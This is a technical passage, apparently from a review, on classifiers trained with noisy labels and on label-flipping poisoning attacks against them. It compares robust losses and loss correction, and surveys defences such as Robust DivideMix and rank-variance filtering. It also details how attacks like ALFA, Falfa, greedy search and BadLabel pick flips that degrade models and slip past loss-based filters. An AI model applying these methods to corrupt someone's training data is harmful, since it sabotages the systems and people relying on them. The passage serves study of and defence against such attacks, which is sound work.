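Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained a deep network with clean labels on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The network reached 39.9% accuracy after seven epochs when trained with cross-entropy, but never exceeded 38.3% in 2,000 epochs when trained with absolute error.

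They trace this to how much weight each loss gives, in its gradient, to an example that the model gets wrong. With cross-entropy, the weight is proportional to 1 / p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to the example's label, so an example with p_y = 0.01 gets 100 times as much weight as it does with absolute error. The extra weight speeds up learning from difficult images with correct labels, but it also speeds up memorisation of wrong labels. Absolute error weights all examples equally, which protects against wrong labels but slows learning.

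Generalized cross-entropy sits between the two:

L_q(f(x), y) = (1 − p_y^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1

The generalized cross-entropy loss, (1 − p_y^q)/q, where p_y is the probability the model gives the label, approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0. At q = 1 it is 1 − p_y, or half the absolute error. Zhang and Sabuncu mostly used q = 0.7, which gives an example with a label probability of 0.01 about four times the gradient weight it would have at q = 1. The loss is not quite symmetric, but for ten classes its sum over all possible labels always lies between 11.4 and 12.9, so uniform noise can shift the best classifier only a little.

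They also tried a truncated version, in which the loss is constant whenever the network gives the label a probability of 0.5 or less. A constant loss has zero gradient, so training ignores those examples. This makes the robust loss a loss-based filter, and it depends on the same assumption about which labels the network fits first.

More recently, researchers have looked for other symmetric losses that train models well. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general way to make an ordinary loss symmetric. It also proves that, among losses that treat all classes alike and meet a few basic conditions, only one convex loss (the kind easiest to minimise) is symmetric.

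### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

A symmetric loss needs no information about the noise. If the owner knows the transition matrix T, they can instead keep cross-entropy and correct it. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to do this, both for class-dependent noise.

Forward correction changes the model's predictions before comparing them with the labels. The model predicts the true class, and the matrix turns this into a prediction of the label:

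probability of label j = Σ_i T_ij p_i

Suppose annotators label 30% of dogs "cat" and never mislabel cats. For a photograph with predicted probabilities of 0.97 for "dog" and 0.03 for "cat", the probability of the label "cat" is 0.3 × 0.97 + 1 × 0.03 = 0.32. If the photograph does carry that label, the loss is 1.1 instead of 3.5, because the calculation accounts for dogs being mislabelled "cat".

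Backward correction changes the losses instead. It multiplies the list of losses for all possible labels by the inverse of T. In this example, the corrected loss is 1.43 L(dog) − 0.43 L(cat) for an image labelled "dog", and simply L(cat) for an image labelled "cat". Since 70% of dogs carry the first label and 30% the second, the average for a dog is

0.7 × (1.43 L(dog) − 0.43 L(cat)) + 0.3 × L(cat) = L(dog)

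which is exactly the loss with a correct label. The minus sign causes problems, however. The corrected loss for an image labelled "dog" can fall without limit as the model's probability for "cat" approaches zero. *SIGUA* (2018) notes that a flexible network can exploit this and overfit. Patrini and colleagues found that forward correction worked better, though its guarantee is weaker, since it keeps the best classifier the same but not the loss itself. Researchers have also adapted loss correction to preference labels, where the matrix reduces to a flip rate.

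In practice the owner has to estimate T. Patrini and colleagues train an ordinary model on the noisy labels and look for a "perfect example" of each class, an image that certainly belongs to it. They use the model's predicted probabilities for that image to estimate the class's row of T. If the estimate is poor, the correction can do more harm than the noise. In the Co-teaching experiments, forward correction with an estimated matrix was the best method on CIFAR-10 under 20% uniform noise, with 84.6% accuracy. When 45% of the labels in each class were flipped to the next class, its accuracy was 6.6%, which is worse than random guessing.

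Zhang and Sabuncu compared most of these losses on CIFAR-10. They tested class-dependent noise by taking five of the ten classes and flipping 40% of the labels in each to a similar class.

| Training method | Accuracy with 40% uniform noise | Accuracy with 40% class-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9% | 80.1% |
| Absolute error | 67.0% | 45.5% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 87.1% | 76.7% |
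| Truncated generalized cross-entropy | 87.6% | 82.3% |
| Forward correction, estimated matrix | 83.3% | 83.6% |
| Forward correction, true matrix | 85.1% | 88.1% |

Generalized cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy by five points under uniform noise but did three points worse under class-dependent noise. Zhang and Sabuncu suspect that the class-dependent flips were between classes so similar that the network became confident in the wrong labels.

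The poor results for absolute error conflict with those of Ghosh and colleagues, who found it far more accurate than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with 60% uniform noise (53% against 31%). Zhang and Sabuncu used a deeper network, which was probably harder to train with absolute error. They also scored each method at its best epoch on held-out data, which avoids most of the damage that memorisation does to cross-entropy. Stopping training at the right moment gives some protection against random noise, whatever the loss.

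### The step that fails for chosen flips

In the proof for symmetric losses, the noise rate η was the same for every image, so it could come outside the average. If the rate depends on the image, the same calculation gives

R_η(f) = average of [ (1 − η(x)K / (K − 1)) L(f(x), y) ] + a constant

The multiplier now stays inside the average, so the noisy risk is a weighted version of the clean risk in which images with noisier labels count for less. A classifier that minimises the noisy risk may therefore not minimise the clean risk.

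Ghosh and colleagues showed that part of the result still holds. If some classifier has a clean risk of exactly zero, and the noise rate η(x) is below (K − 1) / K for every image, that classifier also minimises the noisy risk, because a loss of zero remains the lowest under any positive weights. If the best clean risk is above zero, they prove only that the classifier minimising the noisy risk has a clean risk of at most the best one divided by 1 − η_max K / (K − 1), where η_max is the highest noise rate at any image. With ten classes and a highest rate of 80%, this bound is nine times the best clean risk. Their result for class-dependent noise also requires a classifier with zero clean risk. According to *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021), symmetric losses were the only ones known to withstand image-dependent rates without an estimate of the rate at each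 image.

If the attacker has flipped an image's label, η(x) is 1 and the multiplier is −1 / (K − 1). Because this is negative, a classifier lowers the noisy risk by misclassifying that image.

The problem is worse than this, because the calculation still assumes that the wrong label is drawn evenly from the K − 1 others. The sum over all labels, and with it the constant C, came from that assumption. If an attacker always uses the label "cat", the sum no longer appears. The flipped example contributes only L(f(x), cat), which with absolute error is 2 − 2p_cat. This is lowest when the model is certain that the pug is a cat.

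The attacker has to flip most of the labels among images that the model treats alike. If only 12 of 60 pugs are labeled "cat" and the model cannot tell them from the other 48, the absolute error is lowest when the model classifies all 60 as dogs.

Loss correction fails in the same way, even with an accurate matrix. With all 60 pugs labelled "cat", T has 0.06 in the dog-to-cat cell. If the model classifies a pug as a dog with certainty, forward correction gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.06 and a loss of 2.8, whereas the loss is zero if the model classifies the pug as a cat. This happens because the matrix applies the 6% flip rate to all dogs, although only pugs were mislabelled. Zhang and Sabuncu point out a related weakness that exists even without an attacker. If a network can memorise its training set and the matrix has its largest entries on the diagonal, the corrected loss is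 lowest when the network reproduces every given label, as with ordinary cross-entropy.

### A bound that holds for any flips

One guarantee still holds no matter how the attacker chooses which labels to flip. It requires only that the loss always lies between 0 and some maximum B.

Let A(f) be the average loss of a classifier f on the n training examples with their correct labels, and A′(f) its average loss after an attacker has flipped a share ρ of them. The two averages differ only in the ρn flipped examples. Each of these can change the total by at most B, so for every classifier

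|A′(f) − A(f)| ≤ ρB

Write f′ for the classifier that minimises the loss on the flipped labels, and f* for the one that would minimise it on the correct labels. Then

A(f′) ≤ A′(f′) + ρB ≤ A′(f*) + ρB ≤ A(f*) + 2ρB

The first and last steps use the limit of ρB, once for each classifier. The middle step holds because no classifier, including f*, has a lower loss than f′ on the flipped labels. Training therefore selects a classifier whose clean training loss is within 2ρB of the lowest possible.

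To see what this is worth, suppose that 3% of the labels are flipped and that some classifier could fit the correct labels perfectly. A misclassified example has a label probability of at most 0.5, which means a loss of at least 1 under absolute error. An average loss of at most 0.12 then means that the model misclassifies at most 12% of the training examples. The same reasoning gives a figure for the other losses:

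| Loss | Maximum B | 2ρB | Most training examples it can misclassify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting errors | 1 | 0.06 | 6% |
| Absolute error | 2 | 0.12 | 12% |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.09 | 16% |
| Cross-entropy, capped at 6.9 | 6.9 | 0.41 | 60% |
| Cross-entropy | none | none | no limit from this argument |

Cross-entropy lacks the bound because it grows without limit as the predicted probability of the label shrinks. A flipped label with a predicted probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8. Better classifiers tend to be more confident on clear images, so an attacker who flips the labels of exactly those images harms them more. Capping the loss, here at its value for a probability of 0.001, restores a bound, but it is too loose to be much use.

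The factor of 2 can be improved. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) constructs a learner whose error is about 1.5 times the share of examples an attacker corrupts, even when the attacker can corrupt them in any way, and proves that this is the best possible in general. However, this is a purpose-built method, and an owner can't get the same result by swapping the loss.

The bound also assumes that training finds the classifier with the lowest loss. If the trained classifier's loss is higher than this minimum, the difference is added to 2ρB. For absolute error on a difficult dataset, the difference could easily be larger than 2ρB. The bound applies to a loss averaged over all the training labels, so it does not cover a filter that discards some of them during training.

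The bound applies only to the average error over the whole training set, which is a more serious limitation for an owner worried about a targeted attack. With 1,500 flips in CIFAR-10, counting errors gives a limit of 3,000 misclassified training images out of 50,000. All 3,000 could be dogs, which would be 60% of the class. Any group that makes up less than 6% of the training set could be misclassified completely without exceeding the limit. The 60 pugs are 3% of their dataset, so a model that misclassifies all of them as cats can still be well within the guarantee.

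The bound does not cover images with a backdoor trigger. When an attacker changes only labels, the training set may contain no images with the trigger, and the model's behaviour on such images then does not affect the average. Two classifiers could have identical losses on every training example even if only one of them responds to the trigger.

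## How does an attacker choose which labels to flip?

When the attacker's goal is simply to raise the model's error, researchers write the search for the best flips as a two-level problem, with the owner's training nested inside it. Take two classes with labels y_i of +1 and −1, and let z_i be 1 if the attacker flips label i and 0 if not. The attacker solves

maximise over z: Σ_j ℓ(w(z); x_j, y_j)

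where w(z) is the model w that minimises Σ_i ℓ(w; x_i, (1 − 2z_i) y_i)

subject to Σ_i z_i ≤ m

The top line adds up the loss ℓ on correctly labelled examples the attacker has set aside. The second line is ordinary training on the altered labels, since 1 − 2z_i is −1 for flipped labels and 1 for the rest. The last line is the flip budget.

Exact search is infeasible, since every set of flips needs its own training run and the number of ways to choose 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images has about 2,900 digits. Measuring the effect of each flip separately and taking the m most damaging is faster but can work very badly, as a very small example shows.

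### Eight photographs on a line

Suppose a single feature places every photograph between 0 and 10, with cats below 5 and dogs above 5. The training set has cats at 1, 2, 3 and 4 and dogs at 6, 7, 8 and 9. A nearest-mean classifier averages the positions of the training photographs with each label, then gives a new photograph the label of the nearer average. With correct labels, the averages are 2.5 and 7.5, so the boundary is correctly placed at 5. If test photographs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, each 0.1 that the boundary moves away from 5 adds one percentage point of error.

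| Flipped photograph | Average of "cat" labels | Average of "dog" labels | Boundary | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat at 1 | 3.00 | 6.20 | 4.60 | 4.0% |
| Cat at 2 | 2.67 | 6.40 | 4.53 | 4.7% |
| Cat at 3 | 2.33 | 6.60 | 4.47 | 5.3% |
| Cat at 4 | 2.00 | 6.80 | 4.40 | 6.0% |
| Dog at 6 | 3.20 | 8.00 | 5.60 | 6.0% |
| Dog at 7 | 3.40 | 7.67 | 5.53 | 5.3% |
| Dog at 8 | 3.60 | 7.33 | 5.47 | 4.7% |
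| Dog at 9 | 3.80 | 7.00 | 5.40 | 4.0% |

If the attacker can flip only one label, the choice hardly matters. The best flip causes 6% error and the average flip causes 5%. The choice matters more with two flips. Flipping one cat label and one dog label leaves the boundary exactly at 5 because the two changes cancel, and 16 of the 28 possible pairs cancel this way. Two random flips therefore do less harm on average than one.

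| Flips | Possible sets | Average error | Error from the best set | Error from adding the best flip each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 28 | 3.6% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| 3 | 56 | 10.1% | 99.3% | 17.1% |

(The average for three flips counts four sets in which the two averages coincide as 50% error.)

An attacker who chooses one flip at a time flips the cat at 4, then the cat at 3, then the cat at 2. But the best set of three flips is the cats at 1 and 2 and the dog at 9, which includes neither of the two flips that do the most harm alone. After these three flips, the photographs labelled "cat" average 5.33 and those labelled "dog" average 4.80. The "cat" average is now higher than the "dog" average, so the classifier gets nearly everything backwards.

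Three flips out of eight is a very large budget, and a real dataset would be harder to attack. The example still shows why the attacker can't just rank the labels by the effect of flipping each one. Ranking works only if those effects add up, as they do in some models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) covers models in which each training label contributes separately to each class's score. To attack these models, the attacker sorts the labels by how much a flip would reduce the leading class's margin, then flips them, starting with the largest reduction, until that class no longer leads. The paper proves that no smaller set of flips would be enough.

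### Attacks on support vector machines

Most early work attacked the support vector machine, a model that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The boundary is straight in the basic version, but a kernel function lets it curve.

*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert a support vector machine. The attack generates many candidate sets of flips and keeps the one that causes the most error. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) explains that the candidates favour examples that the clean model classifies easily, because a wrong label there moves the boundary a long way. The attack also draws a random line through the data and favours flips that agree with it, so that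 they all push the boundary in the same direction instead of cancelling out, as most pairs did in the example above.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, first tried to find the exact best set of labels to flip. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and they stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. Their approximation, ALFA, takes about three seconds on a set of that size.

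ALFA looks for labels that seem badly wrong to the clean model but that some other model would fit well:

minimise (loss of the new model on the new labels) − (loss of the clean model on the new labels)

The first term also includes the usual penalty for a complicated model. ALFA lets each label be partly flipped, by a fraction between 0 and 1, and alternates between two easy problems. It trains a new model with the fractions fixed, then finds the best fractions for that model within the budget. The process converges after five to ten rounds, and ALFA flips the labels with the largest fractions. Its objective includes low loss under the poisoned model, which makes the flipped labels harder for loss-based filters to detect.

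On an artificial set of 100 training points, 20 flips chosen by ALFA raised the error of a curved-boundary model from 3.2% to 32.4%, while 20 random flips hardly changed it. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert then took ten real datasets, with 200 training examples from each, and measured what share of the labels they had to flip before the model did no better than guessing. They compared ALFA with random flips and with two simple rules. Averaged over the ten datasets, their results are:

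| Labels flipped | Share needed, straight boundary | Share needed, curved boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the boundary | 71% | 63% |
| At random | 42% | 27% |
| Furthest from the boundary | 28% | 17% |
| Chosen by ALFA | 27% | 11% |

Flipping the ambiguous examples near the boundary, which is roughly what a careless annotator does, was by far the least effective strategy. But those were the best single flips in the eight-photograph example, so the best labels to flip depend on the learner as well as the data. Against a straight boundary, the optimisation was barely more effective than flipping the easiest examples. On one dataset of gene sequences, ALFA needed slightly more flips than random choice (44% against 43%).

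These training sets are very small, and the results depend on their size. With a curved boundary and a dataset of census records, ALFA needed to flip 7.7% of the labels when there were 100 examples, 12.0% with 200 and 14.1% with 300. Applying any of these percentages to a set of 50,000 images would be risky.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues compared four attacks on five datasets, with 500 training examples from each. When 20% of the labels were flipped, the attacks raised the error to nearly 50%, while random flips and the two simple rules barely reached 30%. The most damaging attack, which was also the slowest, built groups of flips that worked well together.

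Biggio and colleagues had also proposed a defence that corrects the kernel to allow for wrong labels. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert found that the corrected model withstood random flips but still degraded badly under ALFA.

### Greedy search and linear programming

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes an attack that adds one flip at a time. At each step, the attacker tries flipping each remaining label, retrains the model each time, and keeps the flip that most raises the loss on a separate validation set. This method found 17.1% instead of 99.3% in the example above, though it may do better on larger datasets.

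They tested it on a linear classifier with 100 training examples from each of three datasets. Flipping 20 labels multiplied the average error by 2.8 for breast cancer records, 4.5 for spam and 6.0 for handwritten 1s and 7s. They report no results for random flips, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the choice of labels. The study is better known for its defence, which relabels examples whose labels differ from those of their neighbours.

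Greedy search also requires a lot of computation. Choosing 20 flips among 100 examples takes 1,810 training runs. Choosing 1,500 flips in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 would take about 74 million, even with only two classes.

Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, avoid most of this retraining. Their attack, Falfa, has the same aim as ALFA but is built for models trained with cross-entropy, including neural networks. Let the labels be 1 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", let p_i be the clean model's probability that example i is a dog, and let p′_i be the current poisoned model's. With both models held fixed, the part of the objective that depends on the new labels y′_i is

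Σ_i (α_i − β_i) y′_i, where α_i = log((1 − p′_i) / p′_i) and β_i = log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

This is a weighted sum, so a linear-programming solver can minimise it within the budget. Every flip uses the same share of the budget, so the solver picks the flips that lower the objective most. Suppose the clean model gives a dog photograph a probability of 0.97 of being a dog and the poisoned model gives it 0.40. Then β is −3.48 and α is 0.41, and changing the label to "cat" lowers the objective by 3.88. If both models gave it 0.97, the flip would leave the objective unchanged.

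Falfa starts from random flips, trains a model on them, picks new flips with the formula, and repeats until the labels stop changing. That took two rounds on average. On its slowest dataset, Falfa finished in 22 seconds, compared with 406 seconds for ALFA.

Chang and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in ten tabular datasets with between 455 and 1,600 training examples. Random flips lowered a small neural network's test accuracy by 1.0 percentage point on average, and Falfa's flips lowered it by 7.6. The average drop for ALFA, which they ran with a support vector machine, was 7.4 points. Falfa lowered accuracy by 11.6 points on one dataset and by 2.3 on another, where the model trained on clean labels was only 66% accurate.

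In the same experiments, accuracy on the training labels, flips included, fell at about the same rate as test accuracy under random noise, so an owner could see that something was wrong. When the attacker chose the flips, training accuracy stayed high, and on the hardest dataset it rose as the attacker flipped more labels. High training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the labels are clean.

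Attacks on deep image classifiers have to approximate the same two-level problem at a much larger scale. This applies both to attacks meant to lower accuracy, such as BadLabel, and to attacks meant to plant a backdoor, such as the FLIP attack of Jha and colleagues.

### Changing a single prediction

For a targeted attack, such as a loan applicant's attempt to get one application approved, the natural measure is the fewest label flips that would change that prediction.

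Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study label flipping against linear classifiers, which split the data with a straight boundary. They assume that the attacker knows the model is linear but not how the owner trains it. They measure robustness as the smallest number of training labels that must change for some linear classifier to fit all the labels and give the target the class the attacker wants. This equals the fewest original labels that a linear classifier can get wrong while giving the target that class.

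They prove that computing this number is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on every large dataset. So they bracket it:

- For the lower bound, they split the training set into small groups, solve each one exactly with an optimisation program, and add up the answers. The best classifier for the whole set is also a candidate in every group, so the sum can't exceed the true number.
- For the upper bound, they add many copies of the target to the training set, all carrying the wanted label, and train an ordinary linear classifier. If it gives the target the wanted class, the number of original labels it gets wrong is enough flips.

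One target was a handwritten 0. Relabelling two 0s as 4s in a training set of about 1,400 digits was enough for a linear classifier to fit the labels and classify the target as a 4.

Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% of the training labels to over 30%. The lower bounds were often too weak to be useful. For the digits, the average upper bound was 10.8 flips and the average lower bound was 0.03. For a set of 80,000 census records, the averages were 2,542 and 87, and the lower bound was zero for at least half of the targets.

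The measure shows that a suitable classifier exists, but training may not find it. When Gupta and colleagues made the flips behind their upper bound and retrained, the model gave the target the attacker's chosen class nearly every time on some datasets but only 17% of the time on the digits. Adding further random flips did not help the attacker, and on the census records it sharply reduced the model's accuracy without making the chosen prediction more likely.

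In the eight-photograph example, the robustness measure can be lower or higher than the number of flips needed to change the nearest-mean classifier's prediction. Suppose the attacker wants a cat at 3.5 classified as a dog. The measure is one, because once the cat at 4 is labeled "dog", a boundary just below 3.5 fits every label. But the nearest-mean classifier doesn't put its boundary there, and changing its prediction takes three flips. For a cat at 0.5, the measure is four, but the three flips that reverse the classifier's predictions are enough to change this one. A learner that doesn't have to fit every label can be vulnerable to fewer flips than the measure suggests, so even a high lower bound doesn't guarantee that a particular model is robust.

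Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, start from the trained model instead. They use influence functions, which estimate how a small change in the training data would shift the model's weights, to predict how much each relabelling would move the target's probability. The attacker must therefore know the model and its loss. Gupta and colleagues ran the method on their 15 datasets, and it found a set of flips for every target on only two of them. When it succeeded, it sometimes needed far fewer flips than the upper bound. On a set of 18,000 tweets it averaged about 220, compared with more than 4,200 for the upper bound, but retraining then gave the wanted class only about half the time.

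### What the attacker has to know

Most of these attacks assume a very well-informed attacker. ALFA needs the training examples, their correct labels, and the owner's learning method. Paudice and colleagues also give the attacker a separate validation set drawn from the same source. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but assume it because an owner who wants assurance needs to know the worst case.

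In the eight-photograph example, an attacker with two flips who knows every photograph's position causes 11.7% error. An attacker who knows only which photographs are cats and which are dogs can still put both flips in the same class, which causes 8.3% error on average. An attacker who knows nothing causes 3.6%, so most of the benefit of knowledge in this example comes from knowing the classes.

The three-flip attack is much more fragile. If the owner has one more dog photograph, at 9, that the attacker never saw, the "dog" labels average 5.5 instead of 4.8 and the two averages no longer swap sides, so the error drops from 99.3% to 4.2%. An attack tuned to the exact training set can do the most damage, but it also loses the most effectiveness when the attacker is wrong about what the set contains.

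There is less evidence from real data. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues left the study of attackers with limited knowledge to future work. Their results suggest that such attackers could still do well, because flipping the easiest examples worked almost as well as ALFA against straight boundaries, and an attacker could probably guess which examples are easy from a model trained on similar data.

An attacker who doesn't know the owner's model can also build a substitute, choose flips that damage it, and hope they damage the owner's model too. Zhao, An and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* and found that linear models made better substitutes than nonlinear ones. Gupta and colleagues varied the loss function instead. They chose flips using one of three losses and trained the victim with each of the three in turn. On the census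 records, the number of flips that worked best was the same for every pairing, so not knowing the loss seems to have mattered little. In all of these tests, however, the attacker could see every training example.

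## How much accuracy do noise-robust methods lose to chosen flips?

Researchers who train models on noisy labels and researchers who attack labels rarely test their work against each other's. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which proposes a defence, leaves out the noisy-label literature because it focuses on flips that an attacker crafts to do the most damage. *XMix* (2026) extends DivideMix and ProMix, a later method of the same family, and reports results for uniform noise at rates up to 98%, class-dependent noise and human errors. The most direct test of noise-robust training against chosen flips is still *BadLabel*, a 2024 study by Zhang, Song and colleagues in which the flips were clustered far from any class boundary.

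### How BadLabel picks its flips

BadLabel is an attack on ordinary training. The attacker trains a network and, at each epoch, works out how much loss every possible label would bring. In outline, the score of label j on example i is the total

s_ij = Σ_t −log p_ij(t)

where p_ij(t) is the probability that the network gives to class j for example i at epoch t. The attacker then flips the labels with the highest scores until the budget runs out. Adding up over epochs presumably makes the choice steadier, since a single snapshot depends on the network's random start and on when the attacker takes it.

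Two photographs of dogs and three classes are enough to show which flips this favours. The scores here are for one epoch.

| Photograph | Probability of dog, cat, truck | Score for "cat" | Score for "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.970, 0.029, 0.001 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Blurred | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The attack flips the clear photograph first, labeling it "truck". A careless annotator would be more likely to mislabel the blurred one, and to call it a cat. Clear photographs are far from the boundaries between classes, so the flips are too. The flips also form clusters because the network gives similar photographs similar probabilities, so the same wrong label scores highest on all of them.

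A network that trains on the resulting dataset can learn the flipped photographs early, as it could with the 60 mislabelled pugs, because few similar photographs have correct labels to counteract the wrong ones. Many of the photographs that keep their correct labels are harder, so any network learns them slowly. For these two reasons, the wrong labels had lower losses than the correct ones after five epochs.

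A filter that selects examples with low loss then keeps the flipped labels and rejects many of the correct ones, as in the pug example.

### What 11 methods did with the same flips

Zhang and colleagues ran 11 training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20% to 80% of the labels flipped. The accuracies below are each method's highest on CIFAR-10 at any point in training. This favors the methods, since an owner without clean test labels can't tell when accuracy peaks.

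DivideMix reached 95.1% accuracy with 40% uniform noise but 58.4% with 40% BadLabel flips. The choice of flips therefore lowered its accuracy by almost 37 points at the same noise rate. Ordinary training with no protection against noise reached 58.8% on the BadLabel flips, so DivideMix gave no advantage there.

Ordinary training got 58.8% accuracy with 40% of the labels flipped and 76.8% with 20% flipped. A network that learned the altered labels as a genuine rule and applied it faithfully to new images would get 60% and 80%. It seems that the network learned these flips as a pattern that carried over to new images, rather than memorising them one by one as it does with random errors. Early stopping can't help much with that. By contrast, under 40% uniform noise, ordinary training reached 81.9% at its best epoch in the comparison by Zhang and Sabuncu, though with a different network.

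The methods did much better when 20% of the labels were flipped. DivideMix reached 84.8% accuracy, eight points better than ordinary training, and ProMix reached 95.0%. ProMix starts from low-loss examples like DivideMix, then adds examples whose given label matches a confident prediction. Whatever the reason, the same 10,000 flips seriously reduced DivideMix's accuracy and barely affected ProMix's. The loss in this study therefore depends on the method and even more on the flip budget, so the study doesn't show that noise-robust methods in general fail against chosen flips.

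### Robust DivideMix

Zhang and colleagues also built a defence, Robust DivideMix. At every epoch, it perturbs the training labels in the direction that increases the loss, which makes the losses of right and wrong labels distinguishable again. It then selects a small set of mostly correct labels and treats the remaining images as unlabelled, much as DivideMix does.

It isn't obvious why making every label worse should separate the good from the bad. A small calculation shows how it can. Cross-entropy increases fastest if the label y moves in the direction −log p, where p is the network's list of probabilities. A step of size λ in that direction changes the loss L to

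L + λ Σ_k (log p_k)²

The added term is large when the network is confident, because confidence means that some of the other classes have tiny probabilities. Take three classes and λ = 0.05, early in training on BadLabel flips:

| Example | Probability of given label | Other two classes | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped label, already learned | 0.97 | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.86 |
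| Correct label, not yet learned | 0.60 | 0.25, 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

The flipped label looks like the better one before the step and the worse one afterwards. The same step does little harm under random noise, because the network is then confident about the true class of clear images whether or not their labels are right. Correctly and incorrectly labeled images therefore receive the same addition, and the wrong labels keep their higher losses.

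With 40% BadLabel flips on CIFAR-10, Robust DivideMix reached 86.7%, 28 points more than DivideMix but still eight points below what DivideMix reaches with the same amount of uniform noise. On CIFAR-100, the older method RoG did better than Robust DivideMix in some settings. RoG trains the network as usual, then replaces its last layer with a classifier built from the typical position of each class's features, leaving out outliers.

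The flips in these tests were also chosen without any knowledge of Robust DivideMix, so the 86.7% does not measure performance against an attacker who knows about the perturbation. Such an attacker could look for flips that the network learns without becoming very confident, and in the calculation above those flips would receive only a small addition to their loss.

### How far the result reaches

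BadLabel's flips are optimized against ordinary training, and all 11 methods are trained on the same flipped labels, so the study measures how well one attack transfers. Flips tuned to a particular method, such as ProMix, might do much more harm than these did.

A much simpler attack would do more harm to ProMix at 20% noise. If the attacker swaps two class names in CIFAR-10, so that all 5,000 dogs are labeled "truck" and all 5,000 trucks are labeled "dog", exactly 20% of the labels are wrong. A method that has only these images and labels, and treats the class names as arbitrary, cannot detect the swap. It will misclassify both classes and reach at most 80% accuracy. Swapping two pairs of classes changes 40% of the labels and limits accuracy to 60%, which is about what ordinary training and DivideMix reached under BadLabel.

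So above some rate, no training method can withstand the flips, because the dataset no longer contains the information needed to undo them. That information has to come from outside, and for these attacks a small amount would help a lot. Anyone who looked at ten photographs labeled "truck" would notice the dogs. BadLabel's flips should be almost as easy to see, since the attack tends to give the clearest photographs the least plausible labels. Accuracy tables don't show that a method can lose 37 points to flips a person would easily catch.

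The budgets are also very large. The smallest in the study is 10,000 labels, almost seven times the 1,500 flips in the running CIFAR-10 example. A small budget does little for an attacker who only wants to lower accuracy. At 20% and 40%, BadLabel lowered accuracy by about one point for each percent of labels flipped. If that rate held at 3%, the loss would be around three points, which would be a nuisance but would not make the model useless. Chang and colleagues' attack on tabular data did slightly less damage per flip.

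### Chosen flips that a filter withstands

A study from May 2026 points the other way. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (Horváth, Sintorn and Singh, 2026) examines data selection, which saves computing time by training on the most useful part of a dataset or by using some examples more often than others. The usual rules favour examples with a high loss or a large gradient, on the grounds that the model has most to learn from them, but mislabelled examples also tend to have high losses and large gradients. With 10% uniform noise in CIFAR-10, a model trained on the quarter of the data with the largest prediction errors reached 27.5% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for a random quarter.

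Their threat model is explicit. The attacker knows the training set, can train a model of their own on the clean labels, and may change any share of the labels below one half before the owner starts. The aim is to lower test accuracy. The owner sees only the altered data and has no verified examples. Horváth and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the flips:

- High-norm flips fall on the examples with the largest gradients under the attacker's model, which are broadly the ones it fits worst.
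- Volatile-margin flips fall on the examples whose margin, the lead of the correct class over its rivals, fluctuates most while the attacker's model trains. This was a first attempt to get past the study's own defence.

For high-norm flips, the new label is drawn at random from the other classes.

The defence uses three small networks, which the owner trains briefly on the altered data. Each one ranks all the examples by loss, from near 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. A mislabelled example tends to be among the hardest for all three, whereas a correctly labelled example near a class boundary may be hard for one network and easy for another. In this invented case, a score that peaks in the middle of the ranking tells them apart:

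| Example | Three ranks | Mean rank r | r(1 − r) | Variance of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 0.95, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Correct, near a boundary | 0.30, 0.80, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.042 |
| Correct, easy | 0.05, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

The owner can keep only the examples with the highest r(1 − r), or train on all the examples but sample each at a rate that grows with the variance of its ranks. With the second option, the owner gives rarely sampled examples more weight so that the average update stays the same.

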